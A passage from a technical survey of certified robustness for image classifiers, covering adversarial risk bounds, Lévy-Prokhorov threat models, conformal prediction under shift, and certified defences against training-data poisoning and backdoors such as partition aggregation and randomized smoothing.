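As a one-dimensional example, suppose two classes are equally common and normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means −2 and 2, and the classifier's threshold is 0. Its clean error is Φ(−2) ≈ 0.023. At r = 0.5, the attacker can push any input within 0.5 of the threshold across it, so the error rises to R(0.5) = Φ(−1.5) ≈ 0.067.

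No other classifier does better, because the attacker can shift every point in each class by 0.5 toward the other class, which gives normal distributions centred at −1.5 and 1.5. Even the best classifier for these two distributions has an error rate of 0.067, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.067. The shifted pair is *least favourable*, like the density f₀ in Huber's estimation problem. At r = 2 the shifted classes coincide, and the best possible error rate is 50%.

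Huber and Strassen gave the general condition under which robust tests have such a pair. For any set A of inputs, let v(A) be the largest probability that a distribution in the neighbourhood gives to A. This function is a *capacity*. It is *2-alternating* if

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all A and B.

Total-variation neighbourhoods satisfy this condition, and so do ∞-Wasserstein neighbourhoods. For the latter, v(A) is the probability under P of A grown by r, which is the set of inputs that the attacker can move into A. The inequality holds because growing A ∪ B gives the union of the grown sets, while growing A ∩ B gives a subset of their intersection. Pydi and Jog use this property to prove that, in Euclidean space, the game between classifier and attacker has an equilibrium in which neither side needs to randomize. The adversarial risk at that equilibrium equals the error rate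 of the best possible classifier on the least favourable pair, which consists of the two distributions, one from each neighbourhood, that are hardest to tell apart.

The minimax theory of robust statistics carries over to norm balls mostly as an existence result. The least favourable pair can be derived in one line for two normal distributions, but nobody can write it down for the distributions of cat and dog photographs. Practitioners also have no counterpart of the clipping rule that they could apply to a network.

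If the two classes are equally common, the smallest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve is ½(1 − D), where D is the smallest share of one class left unmatched when its members are paired with members of the other class at most 2r away. An attacker can move both pictures in such a pair to the point halfway between them, where any label is wrong for one of the two. In the example above with r = 0.5, D is 0.866 and the formula gives 0.067 again. Pydi and Jog calculated the limit for CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), MNIST and two similar data sets. Some of the values were above zero, so at those radii no classifier could be fully robust even on its own training pictures.

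### Most inputs nearby, a few anywhere

The two kinds of corruption combine naturally. In a *Lévy-Prokhorov neighbourhood* all but a share η of the probability mass moves at most r, and the rest can go anywhere. Take the coupling for a distribution in this neighbourhood. On the pairs at most r apart, the classifier errs only where an attack within r would succeed. On the remaining share η it may always err. The worst error rate is therefore at most

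R(r) + η.

If the attacker may also choose the labels of the replaced inputs, the bound is exact as long as it doesn't exceed 1. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that every distribution in the neighbourhood can be reached by moving each input by at most r and then making a total-variation change of at most η. The attacker can therefore first move inputs to reach an error rate of R(r), then replace a share η of all inputs, chosen from those the classifier still gets right. The neighbourhood reduces to the total-variation one when r = 0 and to the ∞-Wasserstein one when η = 0.

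Suppose classifier A has a clean error of 5% and an adversarial risk of 20% at the chosen radius, while classifier B has 7% and 12%. With η = 0.10 the worst error rates are:

| Threat model for test inputs | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R | 5% | 7% |
| Huber contamination | (1−η)R + η | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| Total variation | R + η | 15% | 17% |
| Norm ball | R(r) | 20% | 12% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov | R(r) + η | 30% | 22% |

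The ranking of the two classifiers changes only when the inputs can move by r. The η term adds the same amount to both, so it lowers the figure we can guarantee for each but doesn't help us choose between them.

In practice R(r) is unknown, but a certificate gives an upper bound on it. If the certified accuracy at radius r is 80% and η is 0.10, accuracy under any distribution in the neighbourhood is at least 70%. The 80% is an estimate, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 test images, which a careful analyst would subtract as a margin.

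*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) also shows how to bound adversarial risk without a test set for support vector regression, which fits a band meant to contain the outcomes. The method uses a statistic of the training data to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability that some permitted change puts an observation outside the band. These bounds cover the whole attack region even if the user trains against only a few points in it. The approach extends to other methods that fit a model by solving a similar optimization problem, but it does not directly cover ordinary deep networks.

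### When only the average movement has a limit

Many papers on distribution shift use ordinary Wasserstein distances. The p-Wasserstein distance is at most w if, under some coupling, the p-th power of the distance moved averages at most wᵖ. For p = 1, this limits the average distance itself. Pydi and Jog prove that an attacker with such a budget does at least as much damage as one confined to a norm ball of the same size. This is because an average movement of 0.1, for example, allows the attacker to move a tenth of the inputs by 1 and leave the others alone.

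A certificate at radius r still gives a bound. By Markov's inequality, at most a share (w/r)ᵖ of the inputs can move farther than r. The distribution therefore lies in a Lévy-Prokhorov neighbourhood with η = (w/r)ᵖ, and the worst error rate is at most

R(r) + (w/r)ᵖ for any choice of r.

A small r makes the second term large and a large r makes the first term large, so the best radius is the one that minimizes their sum. For the two normal distributions above and w = 0.1, the best bound with p = 1 is about 0.24, at r = 0.75. With p = 2, which penalizes long moves more heavily, the best bound is about 0.11, at r = 0.55.

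These bounds are loose. With p = 1, the attacker does best by using the budget on the inputs closest to the cut, which raises the error rate to about 0.17. Still, the calculation needs only certified accuracies at several radii, which many papers already report.

### Prediction sets that allow for both kinds of shift

Aolaritei and colleagues apply the Lévy-Prokhorov neighbourhood to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels rather than just one. They score each label by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, so less probable labels score higher. To include the true label 90% of the time, the method takes roughly the 90th percentile of the true labels' scores on held-out calibration pictures and, for each test picture, returns every label that scores no higher. This guarantee holds if the calibration and test pictures come from the same distribution.

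To protect conformal prediction against a shift, one can work with its scores, which are single numbers. If moving an input by r changes its score by at most kr, a Lévy-Prokhorov shift of the pictures with radius r and parameter η becomes a Lévy-Prokhorov shift of the scores with radius kr and the same η. The worst possible 90th percentile is then the clean percentile at 90% + η, plus kr, so for η = 0.05 the threshold is the clean 95th percentile plus kr. For 1,000 calibration pictures, the theorem guarantees that the prediction set includes the true label with probability at least 0.899, averaged over calibration samples and test pictures. Once η reaches the permitted failure rate of 10%, the threshold has no finite limit and the guarantee is trivial.

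The method was tested on MNIST and ImageNet by adding uniform random noise to every pixel and changing a random share of the test labels to a neighbouring class. The mildest of the three settings changed 1% of labels and added noise of up to 0.25, while the most severe changed 5% and added noise of up to 1. Over 30 random splits, standard conformal prediction fell further below its 90% coverage target as the corruption increased, while the adjusted prediction sets met the target.

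The theorem only partly explains that success. It requires a k that holds everywhere, but theoretical values of k gave needlessly large sets, so Aolaritei and colleagues set k = 2 by hand. The evidence for coverage therefore comes from experiments with random noise, and an attacker who searched for the worst pixels might well do more damage.

Their third test used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test pictures come from new camera locations. With suitable values of the two parameters, the sets reached 90% coverage and contained about 7 of the 182 classes on average. They chose these values from the results on the shifted test pictures, which a user without labels from the new locations couldn't do. They leave an automatic way of choosing the parameters to future work.

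### Training against both kinds of corruption

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) uses the same neighbourhood during training. The attacker is assumed to have replaced up to a share η of the training examples and to alter each test input within a norm ball. A third problem is overfitting to the training sample. Adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked versions of its training pictures, overfits more than ordinary training does.

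The *holistic robust* loss is the largest average loss over all distributions that can be reached from the training data in two steps. The first step is a Lévy-Prokhorov change with parameters r and η. The second, which accounts for sampling error, is a change of at most t in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ in the probabilities they give to the same outcomes. When η = t = 0, the holistic robust loss is the loss that adversarial training minimizes.

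They prove that this loss is at least as large as the loss under test-time attack, for all settings of the network's weights at once, with probability at least 1 − e^(−tn + O(1)) for n training examples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, but its O(1) term depends on the size of the space of possible images. That space is vast for photographs, so the formula alone doesn't show that 50,000 pictures are enough.

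The loss also simplifies to a reweighting. It takes the worst loss in each training example's norm ball, puts more weight on the examples where that loss is high, and puts some weight on the single worst possible input. The algorithm approximates both maxima. It searches each ball with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that increases the loss in small steps, and uses the largest loss in the current batch as the worst possible loss. Both approximations can only underestimate the true maxima, and the theorem covers only the exact loss, so the trained networks are not certified in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

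The experiments do show that the loss helps. On CIFAR-10 the average error rates over ten trials were as follows, where "small sample" means training on a random quarter of the data:

| Corruption | Holistic robust | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| Attack on test inputs | 18.5% | 20.2% | 35.4% |
| Small sample, flipped training labels | 25.3% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
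| Small sample, attack on test inputs | 33.0% | 33.8% | 43.9% |
| All three | 36.6% | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Bennouna and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels at random and attacked the test inputs with ten steps of gradient descent within an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. Both are mild forms of the corruption the theorem allows, since a real poisoner would choose which labels to flip and a stronger attack could find more errors. The gain is also smaller when only one type of corruption is present. With flipped labels and no attack, a simpler loss based on total variation alone did equally well, at 25.3%.

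In another test, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they trained for 200 passes through the data. With plain adversarial training, the error rate under attack rose from 46.8% at its best to 53.9% at the end. With the new loss, it rose from 47.8% to 49.6%. Stopping adversarial training early gave 46.9%, lower than either figure for the new loss, although they argue that a good stopping point may be hard to find in practice. The extra computation added less than 6% to the training time on CIFAR-10.

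### Scoring a single prediction by the contamination it survives

Contamination can also apply to what a classifier has learned, with the test input held fixed. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) propose scoring each prediction by the smallest change to the learned distribution that would change the prediction. A high score means that the prediction would stay the same even if the learned distribution were rather wrong, for instance because the training data had too few examples or came from a different hospital. Computing the score doesn't require estimating how wrong the distribution is.

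The method is for *generative* classifiers, which learn a joint probability p(c, f) for every class c and every combination of features f, and predict the class with the highest value. For Huber contamination of this distribution the score is easy to work out. The attacker does best to put all the added mass on the observed features together with the runner-up class. If Δ is the gap between the two highest joint probabilities, the prediction changes once η/(1−η) reaches Δ, so it survives any contamination below

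η = Δ/(1 + Δ).

If the two joint probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, the prediction survives contamination of just under 2%.

Detavernier and De Bock mainly tested naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class. They compared their scores with five measures of uncertainty, including the predicted probability of the chosen class and the disagreement among ten classifiers trained on resampled data. They report that their scores still worked well with small training sets and under distribution shift, where the uncertainty measures got worse. They found no disadvantage to using their scores when data was plentiful and unshifted.

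This form of contamination doesn't transfer well to pictures. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the joint probability of almost any particular one is tiny. Δ is then tiny too, and almost no contamination would be needed to change any prediction. Most neural classifiers also don't learn a joint distribution, because they compute the probability of each class directly from the picture. One could contaminate those probabilities instead, but the score would then rank predictions only by the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and a network that is confidently wrong would still get a high score.

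### Choosing between the models

The choice depends on whether the corruption is rare and unlimited or widespread and small:

| What may be corrupted | Suitable threat model | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Some training examples, in any way | Contamination with share η | How far η can shift what the network learns |
| Every training example, slightly | Norm ball around each training example | How training magnifies small changes |
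| Some test inputs, in any way | Contamination with share η | Clean error and η only |
| Every test input, slightly | Norm ball of radius r | Certified accuracy at r |
| Every test input slightly, and some in any way | Lévy-Prokhorov with r and η | Certified accuracy at r, less η |

The contamination threat model is most useful for training data, because a few bad training examples can change how the network treats every later input, and a better training method can limit their effect. Certificates for training data rely on such methods.

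Breakdown points can't handle the second row, because every example has changed. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, study this case for principal component analysis, which summarizes data by projecting them onto a few directions. Every training point may move by a limited amount in, say, ℓ∞. The damage depends on κ, the largest ℓ2 shift that an ℓ∞ change of size 1 can cause after projection. For data with d numbers per point, κ is at most √d, and the tolerable change is proportional to 1/κ. For each colour channel of CIFAR-10, they found a projection that keeps more than 99% of the signal with κ around 20, compared with a maximum of 32. This improves the tolerance by less than a factor of two, ignoring constants. The result applies to linear projections and does not certify a deep network.

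Anyone who chooses a threat model with corrupted test inputs has to explain what limits η. If one of ten identical cameras might be compromised, η = 0.10 is reasonable, and a certified accuracy of 80% on the pictures from all ten gives at least 70% overall, although the classifier may misclassify every picture from the compromised camera. On a public service where anyone can submit unlimited pictures, an attacker could supply nearly all the traffic, so bounds that assume a small η do not apply. A norm-ball certificate for a particular picture does not depend on η, so it holds however many other pictures the attacker submits.

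## Certifying a classifier trained on contaminated data

An attacker who corrupts training data acts before the classifier is trained, so a certificate against this attacker must cover the training procedure as well as the finished network. A *pointwise* certificate proves that the classifier would give one test image the same label whichever training set the attacker produced. A *distributional* guarantee bounds the error rate on clean test images, much as robust statistics bounds the error of an estimate.

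### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a pointwise certificate against an attacker who may insert and delete any training examples, up to a fixed number. Their method works like this:

1. Compute a number from each training example on its own, such as the sum of its pixel values. Divide by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts.
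2. Train one network on each part. Sort the examples and fix the random seed first, so that the same part always produces the same network.
3. Give the test picture to all k networks and return the label with the most votes. Break ties by a fixed order of the labels.

The rule in step 1 assigns each example to a part independently of the others, so an attacker can't move an example to another part by tampering with the rest of the data. Each insertion or deletion therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote. A changed vote narrows the lead by at most two, which happens when it moves from the leading label to the runner-up.

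Suppose 1,000 networks split 700 to 200, with the other 100 votes scattered. The lead is 500, so the label is guaranteed to survive 250 insertions or deletions (249 if the runner-up wins ties), which is 0.5% of a training set of 50,000 pictures. Altering a picture counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The guarantee therefore holds for only 125 altered pictures, or 0.25%. Changing only a picture's label doesn't change its pixel sum, so each flipped label affects only one part and the guarantee again holds for 250.

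The proof needs no assumption about the clean data. If an attacker has already made 250 insertions or deletions, the clean training set is within 250 changes of the contaminated one, and training on it would have produced the same label. The guarantee for robust mean filtering, however, depends on the stability of clean points that nobody can inspect.

As with norm balls, certified accuracy at a given attack size is a lower bound on accuracy after any one attack of that size. Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose a different poisoned training set for each test image, but a real attacker must use the same one for all of them, so the true accuracy may be higher.

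The vote also helps against backdoors, where the attacker adds a trigger to the test picture as well. The certificate for the triggered picture shows that clean training data would have given it the same label. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protects the user only if the trigger has no effect on networks trained on clean data.

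### Why 0.5% and not 50%

The vote tolerates the corruption of almost half the networks, just as the median tolerates the corruption of almost half the observations. If 1,000 networks all predict the same label, an attacker has to change 500 of their votes. But each network was trained on only 50 pictures, and the proof assumes that one bad picture is enough to control it. Under that assumption, the attacker needs to corrupt only 500 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 1%. With n pictures per network, the certificate can never cover more than a fraction 1/(2n) of the training data. For the median, each observation is its own vote, so n = 1 and the limit is 50%.

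The two figures also measure different failures. At the breakdown point the median's error becomes unbounded, but a label can flip after a small shift in the median. Suppose we classify a population by the sign of its median, and the clean data are normal with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. Huber contamination of 7.4% can move the median below zero, which flips the label.

Smaller parts would raise the ceiling, but they also make worse networks. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show the trade-off:

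| Attack | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Attack size that half of all test pictures survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Flipped labels | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Flipped labels | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
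| Flipped labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 1,000 parts and arbitrary changes, the true label gets only 232 votes on average, so a picture with a vote of 700 to 200 is unusually easy. Nine insertions or deletions amount to 0.018% of the training set.

The figures for flipped labels are much better because the attacker can't change the pictures. All the networks can then share features learned from the whole unlabelled collection, and each needs only a few labels to learn to classify from them. On a two-class version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, a specialized form of this method certified 95.5% of test pictures against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 46%, which is close to the median's breakdown point. This result fits well with my reading that the gap depends on how much each voter has to learn from corruptible data.

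*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Partition aggregation would then be optimal up to a constant factor, provided its networks need as few examples as possible to predict accurately. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* aims to improve that constant by building larger, overlapping training subsets out of small disjoint ones.

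The main drawback is lower accuracy. At 0.3 minutes per network, training 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10 took about five hours on a single graphics processor. However, each prediction requires running all 1,000 networks, and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) warns that the approach may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

### Smoothing the labels or the whole training set

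Randomized smoothing can also protect training data if we treat the training set as the input and add noise to it. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) did this for labels. Their classifier gives the consensus of many classifiers, each trained on a copy of the data in which every label is flipped with a fixed probability. For linear classifiers, they could calculate this consensus directly, without training on the copies, so their certificates hold with certainty. Levine and Feizi report that this method certified half the test predictions on CIFAR-10 against 175 label flips, compared with 392 for the vote among classifiers trained on 1,000 separate parts of the data.

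*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with subsampling to cover altered pictures as well. Its threat model limits how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far each picture may move, how much each label may change, and how far the test picture may move. The defender draws a small random *bag* of training examples, adds noise to them and to the test picture, trains a network and records its vote. The defender repeats this thousands of times to estimate the vote shares, and the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

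A calculation shows why both steps help. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of the training pictures and each bag holds 50 pictures. A bag is free of altered pictures with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. If one altered picture could control a network, the attacker could change each label's vote share by up to 0.395, so the leading label would be safe only if its lead exceeded 0.79.

Suppose that each altered picture has moved by at most ε in ℓ2, and that the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = ε. The noise makes the clean and poisoned bags harder to tell apart. If a bag has s altered pictures, the total-variation distance between its noisy clean and noisy poisoned versions is at most 2Φ(√s/2) − 1, or 0.38 for s = 1. Averaging over s, which has a binomial distribution, gives a limit of 0.165, so a lead of 0.33 is now enough. Rose and Oprea get tighter certificates by replacing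 total variation with a family of distances between distributions.

Limiting how far an attacker can alter each training image improves the certificates only when the limit is small, because noise large enough to hide a large change also hides the image. On MNIST, this limit improved the certificates substantially at an ℓ2 distance of 1. At a distance of 2, they were hardly better than those from plain subsampling, which hold even if the attacker replaces images outright.

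The noise can also enter during training. *DP-SGD*, a differentially private training method, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. Clipping limits the influence of any one example, as Huber's ψ does for an observation. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives poisoning and backdoor certificates from DP-SGD and reports that they are better than those from an earlier analysis of the same method.

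### Removing outliers and bounding the test error

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a distributional approach. The attacker adds ηn poisoned examples to n clean ones. The defender discards examples outside an allowed region, such as those too far from the centre of their class, and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

Assume for now that the region is fixed in advance and that it keeps the clean examples. Take any candidate weights θ. On the poisoned data, their loss is at most

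clean loss of θ + η × (largest loss of θ on any example in the allowed region).

Training finds the weights with the smallest total loss, so the trained classifier's total loss is no higher than that of any other weights θ. Losses can't be negative, so its loss on the clean part alone is also no higher than θ's total. If θ has a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 3 on any allowed example, then at η = 0.03 the trained classifier's clean loss is at most 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. The hinge loss, which penalizes wrong and barely right answers, is never smaller than the error rate, so the clean training error is at most 14%, and so is the test error, apart from sampling error.

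Several steps here don't carry over to deep networks, because training rarely finds a global minimum and the gap between training and test error can be large. The defender also has to choose the region without being misled by the attacker. If the region depends on class centres computed from poisoned data, the attacker can shift those centres and keep the poison inside. Levine and Feizi add that such guarantees assume similar training and test distributions and don't apply to any particular test image.

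### Influence functions for neural networks

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applies the classical influence function to trained models, treating the vector of weights as the estimate.

Let θ̂ minimize the average loss (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) over the training examples, and let H be the *Hessian* of that average, the matrix of its second derivatives. Now add a little extra weight t to one example z. At the new minimum, the gradient of the average loss plus t∇L(z, θ) must be zero. Differentiating this condition at t = 0 gives

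dθ/dt = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Removing z corresponds to t = −1/n, so the loss on a test example changes by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A network with 10 million weights has a Hessian H with 10¹⁴ entries. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹ times a gradient using products of H with vectors, which they can compute without writing out H.

The derivation assumes a smooth loss, training that has reached a minimum, and an invertible H. Ordinary deep networks tend to violate all three assumptions. Common activation functions have kinks, engineers often stop training early, and with more weights than examples the loss is flat in many directions. Koh and Liang add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H to make it invertible, so the result applies to a slightly different problem. The formula also describes a small shift in one minimum, while retraining from scratch may reach a different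 one.

To test the formula, they removed single examples and retrained. The predictions were almost exact for logistic regression, and for a small convolutional network the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones, and that accuracy depended on settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

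Even when every assumption holds, the estimate can be far off for a group of poisoned examples. Consider a linear model with squared loss and one weight θ that responds only to a backdoor trigger. A share η = 0.01 of the training examples carry the trigger and pull θ toward 1, and a penalty λθ²/2 with λ = 0.001 pulls it toward 0. The model minimizes

η(θ − 1)²/2 + λθ²/2,

so θ = η/(η + λ) ≈ 0.91.

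| Change to the training data | Estimated θ afterwards | True θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the poison | 0.83 | 0 |
| Add the poison to clean data | 10 | 0.91 |

In the first row, almost all the curvature in H comes from the poisoned examples. The formula treats that curvature as fixed, but removing the examples also removes the curvature. In the second row, the clean data have almost no curvature in that direction, so the estimate overshoots by a factor of 11.

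A certificate would need to bound this error for every training set the attacker could produce. It would also need to bound the gradient of the worst new example, and that gradient can be enormous if the attacker may insert anything. Influence functions are still useful for deciding which examples a person should check first.

### When the effect of a label is exactly linear

The first-order estimate has no error for a linear model trained with squared loss on fixed features when only the labels change. The labels don't enter the Hessian, and the model's score for a test picture is a weighted sum of the training labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this to certify infinitely wide networks, which behave like such a model under suitable training.

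With two classes, the certificate is simple to compute. Flipping a label changes the sign of its term in the sum, so the attacker's best strategy is to start with the labels whose terms most support the prediction. If the score is 1.0 and the largest of these terms are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1, one flip lowers the score to 0.4, two to 0.1 and three to −0.1. The prediction therefore survives any two flips, but not these three. Mohgaonkar and colleagues extend the calculation to more classes and to partition aggregation, where they compute how many flips each network can withstand instead of assuming, as the original proof does, that it can't withstand any.

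That assumption makes the original certificate much weaker than it needs to be. With the data split into 10 parts, the original certificate can't exceed 5 flips. On CIFAR-10, the new certificate reached a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, so splitting the data further reduced certified robustness.

The certificate applies to idealized, infinitely wide networks. The gap between a real network and its infinitely wide counterpart shrinks as the width grows, but without the constants in the bound on that gap, the certificate isn't a proof for the real network. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that such theorems may explain why very wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, another network had already learned the features from unlabelled pictures, and the attacker was not allowed to alter those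 pictures.

### Filtering the features a network has learned

Raw pixels fit the assumptions of robust mean estimation badly, so an obvious idea is to filter learned features instead. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record its internal features for all examples with a given label. They then filter these features along the direction of largest variance, much as in robust mean estimation, and retrain.

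If a share η of a class has a mean at distance Δ from the mean of the rest, along a direction in which each group has variance 1, the variance of the whole class in that direction is 1 + η(1−η)Δ². For η = 0.05, this is 2.7 when Δ = 6, which is easy to notice, but only 1.05 when Δ = 1.

Missing the second group would be harmless when estimating a mean, since the group moves the average by just 0.05. But a backdoor attacker needs the network to link the trigger to a label, regardless of the class average, so poison that the filter misses may still work.

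Clean classes can also fail the test. If crossed sevens make up 3% of all sevens and lie at Δ = 6, they double the variance in that direction, and the filter removes them as if they were poison.

More seriously, the suspect data trained the network that computes the features. In robust estimation the attacker leaves the remaining clean points unchanged, but here the attacker also influences the features of every clean picture, and can choose poisoned examples that the network learns to place among the clean ones. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that defences that try to detect and remove poisoned examples have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

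A conditional certificate is possible if the features come from a network the attacker did not influence. Suppose we classify each picture by the nearest class mean in feature space, and a robust estimator finds every mean to within e. Errors in the means then change each distance by at most e, so the label matches the one the true means would give whenever the second-nearest mean is more than 2e farther away than the nearest. The bound e still depends on an unverified assumption about the clean features. The estimator also needs on the order of d/η² pictures per class. With d = 512 features and η = 0.1, that is about 51,000, ignoring constants, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class.

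In *Sever*, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) instead filter gradients and prove that the trained model stays close to the clean one. Levine and Feizi note that this guarantee also requires assumptions about the clean distribution.

### Certified results from 2026

| Work | Training data | Attack | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Oprea | MNIST, ones and sevens | 2% of pictures moved by up to 1 in ℓ2, test picture likewise, labels intact | Over 45% accuracy |
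| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, trusted features | 219 flipped labels (0.44%) | Half of the correctly classified test pictures |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, trusted features | Up to 1,000 flipped labels (2%) | Some accuracy left |

Rose and Oprea's result clearly improves on the earlier method they compare it with, which adds noise to the whole training set and certifies nothing useful beyond 0.5%. But the task has only two classes, so a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "one" would have a certified accuracy of about 50% against any amount of poison, which is higher than Rose and Oprea's 45%.

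Levine and Feizi certified half of all test pictures against 392 flips in 2020, using 1,000 parts, so the figure of 219 flips isn't a record either. The new finding is that a few parts, or a single model, can give strong certificates. The single model withstood up to 1,000 flips, well above the maximum of 500 for a vote over 1,000 parts.

For ordinary gradient training, exact certificates exist only for tiny problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. On 100 artificial data points and a linear model with nine features, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only for fewer than six flipped labels. With more flips, it returned valid but inexact bounds. The certificates also assume a fixed random seed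 and a fixed order of the training examples.

*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) acknowledges that certified defences generally sacrifice considerable ordinary accuracy. It recovered between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the stronger guarantees by choosing better initial weights. Weights pretrained on other data are another option, but the threat model must then include whoever supplied that data. The largest certified numbers so far all assume that the attacker cannot touch certain data or features, so a buyer comparing certificates should ask which ones.

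## Choosing a norm and a radius for altered images

A norm ball suits an attacker who can alter every test image slightly. Choosing the ball takes four steps:

1. List everything the attacker can do to an image.
2. Find a norm and a radius whose ball contains all of those changes.
3. Find the largest radius at which every image in the ball still deserves the original label.
4. Check both radii on data, by measuring real alterations and by asking people to label altered images.

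The ball works if the radius from step 2 is no larger than the radius from step 3. Otherwise no radius works in that norm, because any ball large enough to include all the attacks also includes images whose correct label has changed.

Suppose an attacker controls a program that hides watermarks in pictures by rewriting the two lowest bits of every 8-bit value. Two bits hold a number from 0 to 3, so no value can change by more than 3/255. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 3/255 therefore contains every change the program can make, and changes that small wouldn't alter a photograph's correct label. Measuring some of the program's output could reveal a mistake in this argument, such as overlooking that the program also resizes pictures. Measurements alone can't establish the radius, though, because the largest change in a sample may be smaller than the largest possible one.

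### Converting between norms

The available certificate may use a different norm from the one that describes the attacker. If no value moves by more than ‖δ‖∞, then

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d‖δ‖∞²) = √d ‖δ‖∞.

For an image with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers an ℓ∞ radius of at most r/√d, because changing every value by r/√d produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of exactly r.

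CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009, or about 2.3/255. That isn't enough for the watermarking program, which needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.65. For images with 150,528 values, covering an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues.

The other conversions follow from similar inequalities:

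| Certificate of radius r in | ℓ1 radius covered | ℓ2 radius covered | ℓ∞ radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| ℓ2 | r | r | r/√d |
| ℓ∞ | r | r | r |

The last row is less favorable than it looks because ℓ∞ radii are usually tiny. A certificate at 8/255 in ℓ∞ covers an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, since an ℓ2 attacker may put the whole perturbation into one value.

A classifier may be more robust than the conversion can prove. The linear classifier with weights 3 and 4 had an ℓ2 radius of 2, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. Its true ℓ∞ radius was 1.43. If all the weight were on one input and the ℓ2 radius were still 2, the true ℓ∞ radius would be 2. With 3,072 inputs, the conversion can understate the radius by a factor of 55, so a method that certifies the right norm directly is worth looking for.

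In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi (2022) certify robustness under an unusual measure, the sum of |δᵢ|^p with p between 0 and 1, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th input value. For p = 1/2, changing a value by its full range of 1 adds 1 to the sum and changing it by 0.01 adds 0.1, whereas ℓ0 counts either change as 1. The measure could describe a physical attack that completely changes a few pixels and slightly affects others. An ℓ1 certificate of radius r also covers radius r in this measure, because |δᵢ| ≤ |δᵢ|^p when no value changes by more than 1. Levine and Feizi report that certifying the measure directly gives much stronger guarantees than converting an ℓ1 certificate in this way.

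### How far apart the classes are

The data also set an upper limit on the radius, because no classifier can be fully robust at radius r if two images with different labels are less than 2r apart.

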